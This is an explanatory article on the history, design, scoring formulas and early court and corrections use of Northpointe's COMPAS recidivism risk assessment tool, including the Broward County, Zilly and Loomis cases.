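# COMPAS before 2016: the origins, design and early use of Northpointe's risk assessment tool

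## Who created COMPAS, and why?

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial questionnaire and scoring system. American jails, courts, probation departments and prisons use it to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime and to identify problems in the person's life that treatment might address. Tim Brennan, a statistician, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections program in northern Michigan, created it in the late 1990s at their company, Northpointe. Few people outside corrections had heard of it before May 2016, when the news organization ProPublica published an investigation of its scores in Broward County, Florida.

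### Risk assessment and its four generations

A risk assessment uses facts about a person to estimate how likely they are to reoffend. COMPAS is an actuarial risk assessment. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) defines an actuarial instrument as one that gives each item, such as a history of substance abuse, a value and uses those values to calculate that likelihood. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) compares this method to car insurance. An insurer knows how often drivers with a given age and record have crashed before, but not which drivers will crash.

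Officials consult such estimates at nearly every stage of a criminal case. A judge may see one when setting bail and another in the presentence report after a conviction. Probation departments use them to decide how closely to supervise someone, prisons to choose a security level or a program, and parole boards to decide on release. By May 2016, when ProPublica published its investigation *Machine Bias*, judges in nine states were receiving results from various risk assessment tools at sentencing.

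Many of these tools also measure "criminogenic needs". In *Connecting the Dots*, a Northpointe white paper, Brennan and Ilarraza (2015) define a criminogenic need as a factor that correlates significantly with recidivism (a new offense after the assessment) and that treatment can change. A past conviction meets only the first condition, since no program can remove it. Antisocial friends, drug use and a lack of job skills can meet both. The distinction matters because of risk-need-responsivity, a doctrine that the psychologists Andrews, Bonta and Hoge published in 1990 and that most American correctional associations later adopted. Under this doctrine, agencies should reserve intensive treatment and supervision for high-risk people, aim that treatment at their criminogenic needs, and match the program to the person. To follow it, an agency has to measure needs as well as risk.

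*Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (2021), a Florida State University study, sorts risk assessment tools into four generations, as researchers usually do. In the first, a clinician or an officer judged risk from experience, without a real tool. The second replaced that judgment with a checklist of items, mostly fixed facts about a person's past, that statistics had linked to reoffending. Third-generation tools, according to the CSG Justice Center's *Risk Instruments Guide* (2020), added items that can change, such as attitudes and substance use, so that a second assessment could show a change in risk. Theory as well as data guided the choice of items. The fourth generation, which the guide says includes COMPAS, ties the assessment to a case plan and to the supervision that follows.

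These labels are loose. The CSG Justice Center lists the Wisconsin Risk and Needs Tool as fourth generation, while minutes from the Wisconsin Department of Corrections list "the Wisconsin risk/needs tool" as third generation, though they may refer to different versions. Northpointe called its own product "fourth generation", a term that describes what an agency does with a score and doesn't indicate how accurate the score is.

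### The jail decision tree

Before COMPAS, Brennan and Wells worked on the narrower problem of where to put people inside a jail. Most American jails in the 1980s did little more than separate men from women, adults from juveniles and sentenced people from unsentenced ones. Staff often had less than 72 hours with an inmate, and seldom had time to verify what he told them. The jails were also filling up. *Objective Jail Classification Systems* (Austin, 1998) gives a national jail population of 256,515 in 1985 and 567,079 in 1997. The National Institute of Corrections (NIC), an agency of the Justice Department, responded in 1986 by funding a project on "objective" classification, in which staff asked every inmate the same questions instead of relying on their impressions.

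One such system already existed in Michigan, where Community Justice Alternatives, the corrections division of a regional council in the state's northwest, had developed a decision tree in 1984 for assigning inmates to custody levels. By 1990 it had put the tree into 16 jails, most of them in Michigan. *Jail Classification System Development* (Austin, Baird and colleagues, 1990) includes the whole instrument in an appendix. Wells edited that volume, and its title page lists him at the same council, in Traverse City. ProPublica later reported that Wells had built a classification system for his jail, which Brennan called "a beautiful piece of work". This was very probably the tree, though the connection is not explicit in either source. Brennan wrote the account of the decision-tree approach for the final report of the same NIC project, according to its executive summary (Austin, Baird and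 colleagues, 1989). He also spoke to the participants about over-classification, or holding people in tighter custody than they need.

The tree works by elimination. After a medical and suicide screening, and before an inmate joins the general population, an officer goes through nine questions:

1. Is the current charge or conviction an assaultive felony?
2. Does the inmate have earlier convictions for assaultive felonies?
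3. Has the inmate escaped, or tried to escape, from a secure facility?
4. Does the record show three or more felony convictions in the last five years of "street time", meaning time outside a correctional facility?
5. Are there outstanding warrants, detainers or other pending charges that pose a security risk?
6. Has the inmate been a behavior problem in custody, now or in the past?
7. Is the inmate still awaiting sentence?
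8. Is the most serious current conviction a felony or a misdemeanor?
9. Does the inmate have close family in the area, a year's residence there, or steady recent work?

Each answer selects a branch, and each branch ends at one of eight custody levels. Level 1 is a single cell under the tightest security, levels 3 to 5 are medium custody, and levels 6 to 8 are minimum. For example, if a man is awaiting sentence for theft and the answer to each of the first six questions is no, the seventh question places him at level 5, a temporary medium assignment. After he is sentenced, only the last two questions remain, and he will probably move down to minimum custody. The officer can override the result but has to write down a reason, and staff review each case every 60 or 90 days.

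The NIC project's instrument added up points instead. An escape from a medium- or maximum-security facility scored 7, enough by itself for maximum custody. Otherwise, a total of 11 or more meant maximum custody, 6 to 10 medium, and 5 or fewer minimum, unless another jurisdiction had a warrant or detainer out for the inmate. The instrument subtracted a point each for being 26 or older, for six months of work or school before the arrest, and for a year at one address. The Michigan developers preferred a decision tree because it was easy to teach, followed common sense, and needed no arithmetic.

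Austin and colleagues found that officers overrode the jail classification systems they studied, both decision trees and point scales, in at most five percent of cases. They suggested that staff either agreed with the recommendations or had grown reluctant to use their own judgment. Austin later advised that discretionary overrides should run at about 5 to 15 percent, which makes reluctance harder to dismiss as an explanation. He also judged the two formats about equally valid. But validity here meant sorting people by their risk of disruption and violence inside the jail, and the items reflected law and policy more than research on prediction. A good record of assigning people to cells is therefore weak evidence that the same designers could predict arrests after release.

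### Northpointe and the Level of Service Inventory

Brennan and Wells founded Northpointe in 1989, when Brennan was a professor of statistics at the University of Colorado. They shared an interest in what Brennan called "quantitative taxonomy", the measurement of traits such as intelligence and extroversion. Wells seems to have kept his post at the council for a time, since the NIC volume of October 1990 still lists him there. By February 1998 the company, in full Northpointe Institute for Public Management, held the copyright on the decision-tree forms that Austin reprinted.

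The Level of Service Inventory (LSI), developed in Canada, was already an established score for predicting reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes it as one of the most popular commercial risk scores. "I found a fair amount of weakness in the LSI," Brennan told ProPublica. The published interview does not list the weaknesses, but it reports that he wanted a tool that would address the major theories of why people commit crimes.

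The Wisconsin Department of Corrections classes the LSI-R, the revised version of the LSI, as a third-generation tool, and describes that whole generation as based on theories of criminology. Brennan was therefore more likely objecting that the LSI covered too few theories than that it had none.

Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* sets out six theories of crime. According to social learning theory, people copy behavior they see rewarded. Subculture theory attributes crime to groups in which it is normal, and control theory to weak ties to family, work and conventional values, which leave a person with less to lose. A fourth theory concerns failed socialization and a personality without guilt or empathy. In opportunity theory, crime occurs when a motivated offender meets an unguarded target. In strain theory, it results from the gap between the success a society holds out to people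 and their legitimate means of reaching it.

The practical argument for covering them all is that each theory predicts its own pattern of needs. In Brennan and Ilarraza's examples, poverty, poor schooling, unemployment and unstable housing together suggest strain, while antisocial friends, a high-risk lifestyle and co-defendants suggest opportunity. Two people with the same risk score could show these two patterns, and a probation officer who saw only the score would have no reason to plan differently for them. COMPAS was a tool for deciding what to do with people under supervision, as the "Alternative Sanctions" in its name suggests. Brennan later testified that he had at first wanted to keep it away from the courts.

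Brennan and Wells had been making the same complaint about prisons. In *Enhancing Prison Classification Systems*, an NIC-funded study of how seven state prison departments used information technology, Brennan, Wells and Alexander (2004) devoted a section to the weakness of theory in classification. They also expected classification to draw on broader information and serve several goals at once, much as COMPAS did.

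The most obvious drawback of COMPAS's breadth is the time it takes to administer. The Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, a Justice Department profile of the tool, lists 137 items and a completion time of one hour. Northpointe acknowledged the trade-off between coverage and brevity, and let agencies choose which scales to run. A more serious problem is that poverty and joblessness, which are central to strain theory, correlate with race in the United States. Brennan conceded this to ProPublica, but said that if such items are omitted, "accuracy goes down".

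### Three dates for one tool

The company's own documents and a Justice Department profile give different dates for the start of COMPAS. Northpointe's 2012 guide says it was "first developed in 1998", and *Let's Connect the Dots*, a question-and-answer page from the company under its present name, equivant, says it was "first introduced" that year. Equivant's *Behind-the-Scenes*, a page promoting a newer version, dates the original development to 1996. The Justice Department profile gives 2004.

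COMPAS cannot have originated in 2004, the last of these years, because New York State began piloting it with people on probation in 2001, as ProPublica reported. The 2004 date more likely refers to a revision. The updated norms in the 2012 guide, the sample of past assessments against which the software ranks each new person, came from more than 30,000 assessments between January 2004 and November 2005. A profile writer could easily have mistaken the start of that sample, or a new edition built around it, for the tool's origin. *Evaluating the Predictive Validity of the Compas Risk and Needs Assessment System* (Brennan, Dieterich and Ehret, 2009) still described COMPAS as "recently developed", which could have added to the confusion.

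The conflict between the 1996 and 1998 dates is harder to resolve. Work may have begun in 1996, with the first release in 1998. That would fit the word "introduced" but not the guide's "first developed", and the company has not explained the difference. The 1998 date is better supported because it appears in the older, more technical document and on a later company page.

### From Northpointe to equivant

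On May 3, 2011, Constellation Software (2011), a Toronto company that buys makers of specialized software, announced that its subsidiary Volaris Group had acquired Northpointe. The price was not public. Northpointe served more than 200 correctional agencies in North America from offices in Traverse City and in Golden, Colorado. In *Volaris Group Acquires Northpointe Institute for Public Management*, Hill quotes Wells, still Northpointe's chief executive, welcoming Volaris's record of "committing to the businesses they acquire". Volaris grouped Northpointe with CourtView Justice Solutions, which sold case management systems to courts and prosecutors.

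On January 9, 2017, Northpointe, CourtView and a third sister firm, Constellation Justice Systems, took the single name equivant, with headquarters in Canton, Ohio. The blog post *Some Big Court Technology Corporate News* (2017) reproduces the press release, in which Jeffrey Harmon, the general manager, explained the change by saying that the three firms often dealt with the same agencies, "at times confusing our customers and fragmenting our service delivery".

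No evidence links the name change to ProPublica's investigation, published less than eight months earlier. The press release does not mention the controversy, but a company escaping bad publicity would be unlikely to say so. The circumstances are stronger evidence against a connection. Two of the three renamed firms had no part in the dispute, and the businesses were already merging. CourtView Justice Solutions' *Northpointe and CourtView Launch COMPAS Specialty Court* (2016), a release dated June 14, 2016, lists Harmon as general manager of both companies and has him announcing a joint product. Equivant also kept using the COMPAS name, which was the one most exposed to criticism, and a later contract amendment with the Judicial Council of California still identifies the contractor as "Northpointe Inc. d/b/a equivant". The bad press may have made a new name more welcome, but the company's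 stated reason is enough to explain the change.

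## What does COMPAS ask, and how does it compute a score?

The company has sold COMPAS Core, the main adult version of the tool, under both of the company's names as a web-based questionnaire. Software turns the answers into a bar chart with one bar for each scale. An officer, the "screener", starts an assessment by entering the current offense and criminal history from official records. The rest of the information comes from the person being assessed. Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), a set of answers to agencies' questions, lists three ways to collect it. The person can fill in a form alone, the screener can read the questions aloud word for word, or the two can work through them in a "guided discussion". For one item, the screener records from observation whether the person is "a suspected or admitted gang member".

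An agency that runs only a few scales can finish an assessment in ten minutes. The number of questions also varies: *COMPAS Validation Study* (2016) describes a version with 116 instead of the usual 137. Race is not one of the questions, as ProPublica noted in *Machine Bias*. The scales cover five broad subjects:

| Subject | Scales | What the items cover |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | Criminal Involvement, History of Noncompliance, History of Violence, Current Violence | Arrests, jail and prison terms, failures on probation or parole, weapons, injuries to victims |
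| Relationships and lifestyle | Criminal Associates/Peers, Substance Abuse, Leisure and Recreation, Criminal Opportunity, Social Isolation | Friends' arrests and drug use, the person's own drug use, boredom, idle time |
| Personality and attitudes | Criminal Personality, Criminal Thinking | Temper, impulsiveness, lack of guilt, excuses for crime |
| Family | Family Criminality, Socialization Failure | Arrests and drug or alcohol problems among parents and siblings, the person's own early delinquency |
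| Social exclusion | Financial Problems, Vocational/Education Problems, Residential Instability, Social Environment, Social Adjustment | Unpaid bills, work and schooling, recent moves, crime in the neighborhood |

Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) lists the questions scale by scale. Some are factual, such as "How often have you moved in the last twelve months?" Others require an estimate, such as "How many of your friends/acquaintances have ever been arrested?", which has the choices none, few, half and most. For the personality scale, the person agrees or disagrees with statements like "I'm really good at talking my way out of problems." Livingston County's *Interview Questions*, a form from New York State, includes the statement "A hungry person has a right to steal", with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

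People may lie or answer carelessly, so the software runs three checks. One uses bizarre and very unlikely items to catch people who are trying to look good, and another detects random answers. The third compares the predicted risk with the person's history and flags cases where the two clash. Northpointe set these checks to flag the most suspect 5 to 10 percent of people, and advised a closer interview when the third check flagged someone.

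### Need scales, risk scales and the 137 items

Need scales describe a person's problems to help with treatment planning, and Northpointe wrote in the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* that they are "not meant to be predictive". Each score seems to be a simple sum of points for the answers. Criminal Associates/Peers, for example, has seven items. Four ask how many of the person's friends have been arrested, have served time, belong to gangs or take drugs regularly, and three are yes-or-no questions about the person's own gang membership. The guide gives the scale a range of 7 to 22 points, which is what results if the "none" to "most" answers earn 1 to 4 points and the yes-or-no answers earn 1 or 2. On that scoring, a person would get 11 if they had no gang ties, a few of their friends had been arrested and served time, and half of their friends took drugs regularly. The question about friends'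 drug use also counts toward the Criminal Opportunity scale.

A risk scale predicts an outcome. The two most important here are the General Recidivism Risk Scale, which predicts any new misdemeanor or felony within two years, and the Violent Recidivism Risk Scale, which predicts a new offense against a person. Northpointe also used data on felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan, to develop a pretrial scale that predicts missed court dates and new felony arrests before trial.

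Most of the 137 items are used only in the need scales, which outsiders have often missed. In January 2018 an article in the journal *Science Advances* described COMPAS as predicting recidivism from 137 inputs. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant called this "highly misleading" and said the risk assessment "has six inputs only". The company was right that most items play no part in the prediction, but "six" is also misleading, because several of those inputs are scales made up of many answers. According to the 2012 guide, the violent scale has 28 items and the general one has 25. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, traced 26 questionnaire items into the violent scale, which matches the guide's 28 once the person's two ages are added.

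### The recidivism formulas

The guide presents the Violent Recidivism Risk Scale as a weighted sum of five components:

Violent risk score = − (w₁ × current age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocational and educational problems) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

Each *w* is a weight that Northpointe set based on how strongly that component was related to new offenses against a person in its data. Both ages carry a minus sign, so the score is lower for older people and for people whose first arrest came late. History of noncompliance covers failures under supervision, such as revoked probation, missed court dates and arrests while on probation.

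The formula does not include the current offense. Northpointe's researchers had found that past violence predicts future violence but violence in the current offense does not. They made an exception for domestic and sexual assault, where details of the current offense do help with prediction, and recommended separate instruments for those cases.

The guide gives no equation for the General Recidivism Risk Scale. Northpointe's 2009 document lists three inputs: the Criminal Involvement scale, the Vocational/Education scale and the items on drug problems. Rudin and colleagues interpret the company's documentation as including the two ages as well. However, both Northpointe documents also include criminal associates and early delinquency among the scale's "primary factors" when they describe it in prose.

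So it is uncertain whether a person's friends affect the general risk score. The itemized list is probably the better guide, because Northpointe's 2009 description of the *violent* scale also named criminal associates, along with current violence, and neither appears in the 2012 formula. But by 2012 the company had corrected that description and still left criminal associates in its description of the general scale.

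Northpointe built both scales using data on people starting probation or undergoing a presentence investigation. It designed the general scale to predict any arrest within two years. For the violent scale, the researchers followed people for one to four years and used survival modeling, which accounts for how long each person goes without a new offense. Northpointe did not originally build either scale using data on defendants awaiting trial or people leaving prison, though it later adapted the violent scale for people leaving prison.

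### What stayed secret

Northpointe named the components but treated the weights as a trade secret, so nobody outside the company can recompute a score, even with every answer. In *State v. Loomis*, a man sentenced in Wisconsin argued that this secrecy, among other things, violated his right to due process. The state's supreme court rejected the challenge in July 2016, but required presentence reports with COMPAS scores to include a warning to judges that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors.

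Two Northpointe researchers, Jackson and Mendoza, later answered that every agency using the tool "already has full access to all risk variables, logic, scoring processes". Rudin, Wang and Coker replied in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that "agency" does not include the person being scored. This seems to me the weak point of the company's defense, and it matters most when a clerk has mistyped something. A probation department with the scoring rules could find the error, but it has much less reason to look than the defendant does.

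The secrecy also leaves the published formula open to doubt. The formula gives age a fixed weight, so each extra year should lower the score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues tested this by finding the lowest raw score at each age in the data ProPublica had obtained from Broward County. Those scores should belong to people with no criminal history before the current arrest, because their current age equals their age at first arrest and every other component is at its minimum. If the formula were correct, the lowest scores would fall on a straight line when plotted against age, but they did not on either the general or the violent scale.

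The test works only if nearly every age group includes someone with the minimum on every component. Rudin and colleagues could check this only in part, because they did not have defendants' answers about work, schooling or drugs. If very young defendants seldom had the best possible score for work and schooling, the line would bend even if the formula were linear. But Jackson and Mendoza called the equation a "clearly informal description" rather than defending the linear reading, and wrote that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond the scope of a guide for practitioners. Rudin and colleagues objected, "It is an equation!" The company's answer makes it likely that the software transforms age before weighting it. If so, the published formula has the right inputs and the right direction for each, but oversimplifies the effect of age.

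Anyone who tests whether race influences the scores has to account for age, because a wrong assumption about age can make race appear to influence them. Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica made this mistake.

### From raw score to decile

A raw score means little by itself. In the norm group, the sample Northpointe used to set its norms, raw violence scores ran from −4.06 to 1.85. The software therefore converts each raw score into a decile score from 1 to 10, based on which tenth of the norm group it falls in.

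The 2012 guide offers eight norm groups: prison and parole, jail, probation, and a composite of all three, each for men and for women. According to *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft report on Wisconsin's assessments, Northpointe made the composite by cutting the 30,000 or so assessments behind its norms to 7,381, so that the mix would match the American correctional population. Probation agencies supplied 52.6 percent, state prisons and parole agencies 33.8 percent, and jails 13.6 percent. The sample was 61.6 percent white, 24.9 percent Black and 10.3 percent Latino, and it included 1,700 women.

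The assessments came from just six states, and according to the draft, only New York's included people on probation. More than half of the norm group, which was meant to represent the whole country, therefore came from New York's probation system.

These are the guide's cut-points for the violent scale in the composite group:

| Decile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
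| Highest raw score | −2.9 | −2.5 | −2.2 | −2.0 | −1.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.6 | 1.9 |

Suppose a man's raw score for risk of violence is −1.1. Decile 8 covers scores above −1.2 and up to −1.0, so his decile score is 8. On the risk scales, 1 to 4 counts as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high, so his report rates his risk of violence as high.

A decile ranks a person against a norm group. An 8 places the man above about 70 percent of that group, but it does not mean he has an 80 percent chance of committing a violent offense, or any other particular chance. If violent reoffending is rare in the norm group, most people who score 8 will never be arrested for it. The rank also depends on who is in the group. According to the draft, Wisconsin's probationers scored lower than the composite group on every scale, and its prisoners scored higher. The same answers would therefore put a probationer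 in a higher decile among other probationers than in the composite group.

Some scales do not divide neatly into tenths. On Current Violence, about 70 percent of the composite group had the minimum raw score of 8, and the guide assigns all of them to decile 1. In its table, a raw score of 9 falls in decile 8, which counts as "high".

The cutoffs for the labels also vary by scale. "Highly probable" starts at decile 5 on Substance Abuse, which includes more than half of the norm group, but at decile 8 on Criminal Associates/Peers. The person with 11 points in the earlier example would be in decile 7, labeled "probable", and one more point would change the label to "highly probable".

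### A violent record and a low score

The guide describes a type of case that often puzzled probation officers. A 51-year-old man has arrests for two misdemeanor assaults, a domestic violence offense, a violent property offense and a weapons offense, which put him in decile 10 for history of violence. He was first arrested at 33 and has never failed under supervision. He scores 3 on the Violent Recidivism Risk Scale, which is low. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, with everything else the same, he would score 8.

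The table of cut-points shows roughly how much age affects the score. If the guide used the composite group here, moving from decile 3 to decile 8 takes a rise of between 1.0 and 1.5 in the raw score. Changing the two ages would therefore move the man's raw score by more than the group's standard deviation of 0.89, which is roughly the typical distance between a member's score and the average.

Conversely, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failed supervision can score medium or high for violence with no violent arrests. Northpointe defended both results by arguing that a scale built almost entirely on past violence would predict poorly. It still told officers to examine such cases closely and consider an override. Northpointe expected overrides in 8 to 15 percent of cases.

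### Questions about attitudes and friends

Karp (2023), in *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?*, objects to tools that score people's beliefs, friendships and families. She argues that such items correlate only weakly with recidivism and that nobody has shown they cause it. She also objects on constitutional grounds, because the First Amendment bars evidence at sentencing of abstract beliefs that have no connection to the crime.

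Evan Goyke, a Wisconsin legislator who took the assessment himself, complained that he could not explain or give context for his answers to moral questions, such as whether a hungry person may steal bread. His results indicated a tendency toward an antisocial personality.

The company usually replies, as in equivant's *Risk/Needs Assessments*, that these tools assess needs as much as risk. An officer who wants to steer someone away from old friends, for example, has to ask about them. Karp accepts part of this for COMPAS. She found no attitude or friendship items among the stated inputs of its risk scales, but she adds that it is impossible to be sure, and the conflicting descriptions of the general scale support her caution.

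But an item left out of the risk formula can still affect how officials treat someone. Goyke's report added that he "may need high levels of control", which is advice about supervision. Northpointe also advised that a high score on its Cognitive Behavioral scale, which combines attitudes with friendships, might call for close supervision.

The layout of the reports adds to the problem. A sample report from Northpointe is titled "Risk Assessment" and shows the need scales, with the labels "unlikely", "probable" and "highly probable", directly below the risk scales. The labels refer to the presence of a need, but a reader could easily mistake them for forecasts of crime. Karp quotes a Wisconsin appeal brief in which a lawyer made this mistake, describing his client's criminal personality as "unlikely" to result in recidivism.

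### COMPAS-R Core

The company has since developed a shorter version, COMPAS-R Core. On its page about the new tool, equivant says that customers wanted item weights that are "clear and easy to explain", and presents COMPAS-R Core as meeting that request. This is a notable change, because the company had kept its weights secret in court. The page is undated, but it mentions 25 years of use for the original tool, which suggests the early 2020s. Equivant describes the new version as already in use but does not name any agencies or list the weights.

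## How did Broward County, Wisconsin and other jurisdictions use COMPAS?

The earliest documented users of COMPAS were probation departments in New York State. State officials and county probation directors chose Northpointe in 1999 to build a version for New York, according to *Revised Guidance for the New York Correctional Offender Management Profiling* (2008), a manual from the state's Division of Probation and Correctional Alternatives. Four counties piloted it, and some departments adopted it in 2001 and 2002. ProPublica dates the pilot to 2001, so the pilot and the first adoptions may have overlapped. By 2010 the state had extended the tool to every probation department outside New York City.

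New York used the scores mainly to decide how closely to supervise people. Officers looked up the recommended level of supervision on a grid, with the violence score along the top and the recidivism score down the side. About 125,000 adults were on probation in the state, so the grid was largely a way to ration officers' time.

Officers could also use the assessment when writing presentence reports. The division noted that for someone near the top of both risk scales, one department might recommend intensive probation and another incarceration, depending on local services and the temperament of local judges. It also suggested telling people that COMPAS "does not determine punishments or sanctions". This was true in that a judge made the decision, but a spokeswoman later told ProPublica that judges in nearly all New York counties received the assessments at sentencing.

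In 2004 and 2005, jails in Michigan and Ohio and prisons in Georgia and Wyoming were also using COMPAS to assess people, according to *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*. California used it on prisoners about to be released on parole.

Michigan came to use one version of COMPAS in parole decisions and another for people on probation. Since February 2014, its probation agents have completed an assessment alongside every presentence investigation, according to the Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017). The two were paired because their interviews covered mostly the same ground. In 2012, a committee that included prosecutors, appellate defenders and court officials could not agree on what judges should see from the assessment.

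In August 2015 the department began a pilot in Kalamazoo County, where agents put the need scales into reports for two judges. After a year and almost 350 reports, both judges said the information had not changed their sentences but had helped them match probation conditions to the person. This is only the judges' own impression, but Michigan intended the scales to be used this way and did not want the results to decide between prison and probation.

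### Broward County: scoring people after arrest

Broward County, which includes Fort Lauderdale, turned to COMPAS because its jails were crowded. Inmates had sued in the 1970s, and under the settlement a court-appointed monitor had overseen the jails since 1994. In 2008 the sheriff's office decided to score arrestees instead of building another jail, hoping to find people judges could safely release before trial. David Scharf, who ran the office's community programs, told ProPublica that the system cost about $22,000 a year. He said the county preferred it to other tools because it was easy to use and had "simple yet effective charts and graphs". Labor must have cost more, since about sixteen employees conducted the interviews.

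Broward County began scoring people with COMPAS in May 2008. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, a 2010 Florida State University study, describes the routine. Staff held interviews at the main jail four times a day, once in the morning and three times overnight. They usually interviewed people before the first appearance hearing, at which a judge decides on release. Each assessment took about 20 minutes, including a check of criminal and driving records.

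The pretrial staff used only the scales covering criminal history, violence, failures under supervision, housing, drug use, schooling and work. People arrested in Broward were therefore probably not asked whether a hungry person has a right to steal or how many of their friends had been arrested, questions that later drew much attention.

The software produced three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of recidivism, of violence and of failing to appear in court. If the judge released someone to pretrial supervision, the department's protocol tied the terms to a combined score:

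| Combined score | Supervision before trial |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | A visit every other month and a weekly call |
| 6 or 7 | A monthly visit, two calls a week and several weekly contacts with a case management specialist |
| 8 to 10 | Electronic monitoring, on the staff's recommendation |

The combined score could have been the average of the three scores or the highest of them. It was not a simple sum, because three scores of up to 10 can add up to 30. For a man with scores of 2, 2 and 8, the average of 4 would have meant a weekly phone call, but if the highest score counted, staff would have recommended an electronic monitor.

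The New York State Division of Probation and Correctional Alternatives told pretrial programs to use only the failure-to-appear scale, while Broward also gave its judges predictions of new crimes. COMPAS's other scales might include questions about the alleged offense, which New York prohibited before trial, and might have nothing to do with whether a defendant would return to court.

ProPublica reported that Broward scored nearly everyone it arrested, apart from people facing murder and other capital charges. The Florida State account contradicts this, at least for the early years. Staff assessed people only at the main jail, although the county had four booking sites. They missed some women, whom deputies took to a separate jail, and people with severe medical or mental health problems. They also missed anyone who refused the interview, was too impaired to answer, had a bond low enough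 to pay quickly or left the booking desk with a notice to appear.

The jails recorded 94,253 bookings between January 2009 and June 22, 2010, or roughly 64,000 a year. Staff completed only 9,408 assessments in 2009, about one for every seven bookings. The people scored that year were not a representative sample of those arrested, so testing the tool on them could not show how well it would work for everyone else. Coverage may have improved before 2013 and 2014, the years ProPublica studied.

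Broward also did not calibrate scores separately for men and women. Women reoffend less often than men on average, so a single scale for both sexes can overstate the risk for a woman whose record and answers match a man's. The county could have avoided this by using the separate male and female norm groups that Northpointe offered.

The effect of these scores on who stayed in jail is uncertain. Judge John Hurley, who handled most of the release hearings, began receiving them in March 2009, ten months after the interviews started. The Florida State researchers found it hard to determine how much he relied on them. Hurley later told ProPublica that the scores had helped when he was new to the job, but that he now preferred his own judgment. "I haven't relied on COMPAS in a couple years," he said, which suggests that he stopped around 2014. He may therefore not have used the scores of some defendants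 in ProPublica's data.

One case from that spring shows how hard it is to tell whether a score influenced a judge. Brisha Borden and Sade Jones, both 18, picked up a child's bicycle and scooter but dropped them when the child's mother came running. COMPAS rated Borden high risk and Jones, who had never been arrested before, medium. Hurley raised each bond from the recommended $0 to $1,000, and both women spent two nights in jail. He told ProPublica that he did not remember the case and could not say whether the scores had affected his decision. Across the county, people with higher scores spent slightly longer in jail before trial, but this may be because they were poorer and less able to pay their bonds.

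### Wisconsin: from sentencing to parole

Broward kept COMPAS out of sentencing. "We don't think the [risk assessment] factors have any bearing on a sentence," Scharf said. Wisconsin used it in sentencing, where its Department of Corrections prepared presentence reports with it. The department also used COMPAS to classify prisoners, set supervision levels and plan releases. It selected the tool in 2010, according to a spokesman cited in *State Justice System Uses Racially Biased Test* (Murphy, 2017), and launched it statewide in 2012, according to ProPublica. Jared Hoy, one of the department's officials, gave a talk in 2012 in which he likened the system to a "giant correctional pinball machine", with scores available at every "decision point".

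Counties could use the tool too. State and county staff completed more than 250,000 assessments in the roughly four years to January 2016, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016). Goyke, the legislator who took the assessment himself, spent a little over an hour on it with a corrections agent. He had doubts about the questions on morality, but he wanted police, prosecutors and judges to have the results before they decided on arrests, charges and pleas.

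After a felony conviction, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections attached the COMPAS results to the confidential presentence report. Judges therefore had a chart of risk scores when choosing between prison and probation, but the department told them not to use the scores to make that choice. The report on Eric Loomis, which *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (Rosenberg, 2015) quotes at length, included a notice that risk scores are not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether the person is incarcerated. Hoy's slides for the department, *COMPAS*, also list "In/Out Decision Tool" among the things that COMPAS is not.

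### Paul Zilly and Tim Brennan's testimony

Paul Zilly, a 48-year-old construction worker with a long methamphetamine habit, had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor and Zilly's lawyer agreed on a year in the county jail, followed by supervision. But COMPAS had rated Zilly a high risk for violence and a medium risk for general recidivism. At the sentencing in Barron County on February 15, 2013, Judge James Babler said the assessment was "about as bad as it could be". He rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

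Zilly's public defender appealed and called Tim Brennan, the co-creator of COMPAS, as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing and that his aim had been to reduce crime rather than punish it. "I wanted to stay away from the courts," he said. He said he had "gradually softened" on its use in court because so many decisions are made there, but he still disliked the idea of COMPAS being the only evidence for a decision.

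Northpointe was helping probation officers write documents for sentencing judges at least four years before the Zilly case reached court. New York's 2008 guidance describes a software feature that turned a completed assessment into an editable draft of the presentence report. Brennan may have softened his position by then, or the company may have gone further than he liked.

At a hearing on November 14, 2013, after Brennan's testimony, Babler cut the prison term to 18 months. He said that without COMPAS he would probably have given "one year, six months" in the first place. By his estimate, the score had added six months to the original sentence. Judges seldom state a score's effect so plainly. The score explains only part of the gap between the plea deal and the original sentence, since Babler would probably have gone beyond a year in jail anyway.

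### Eric Loomis and the state supreme court

The Loomis case began with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse in February 2013. Prosecutors said Loomis drove the car. He denied any part in the shooting and said he had driven it only afterward. He pleaded to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales, and the prosecutor cited those ratings as factors in "determining the appropriate sentence".

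On August 12, 2013, Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that the assessment had identified him as a high risk to the community. Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment tools. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision for the two offenses. ProPublica reported eight and a half years in prison, and the state reported a total of sixteen and a half years of prison and supervision. Those figures probably include a sentence in a second case, which the caption of the later appeal also lists. An additional two and a half years in prison and three years of supervision would account for both figures.

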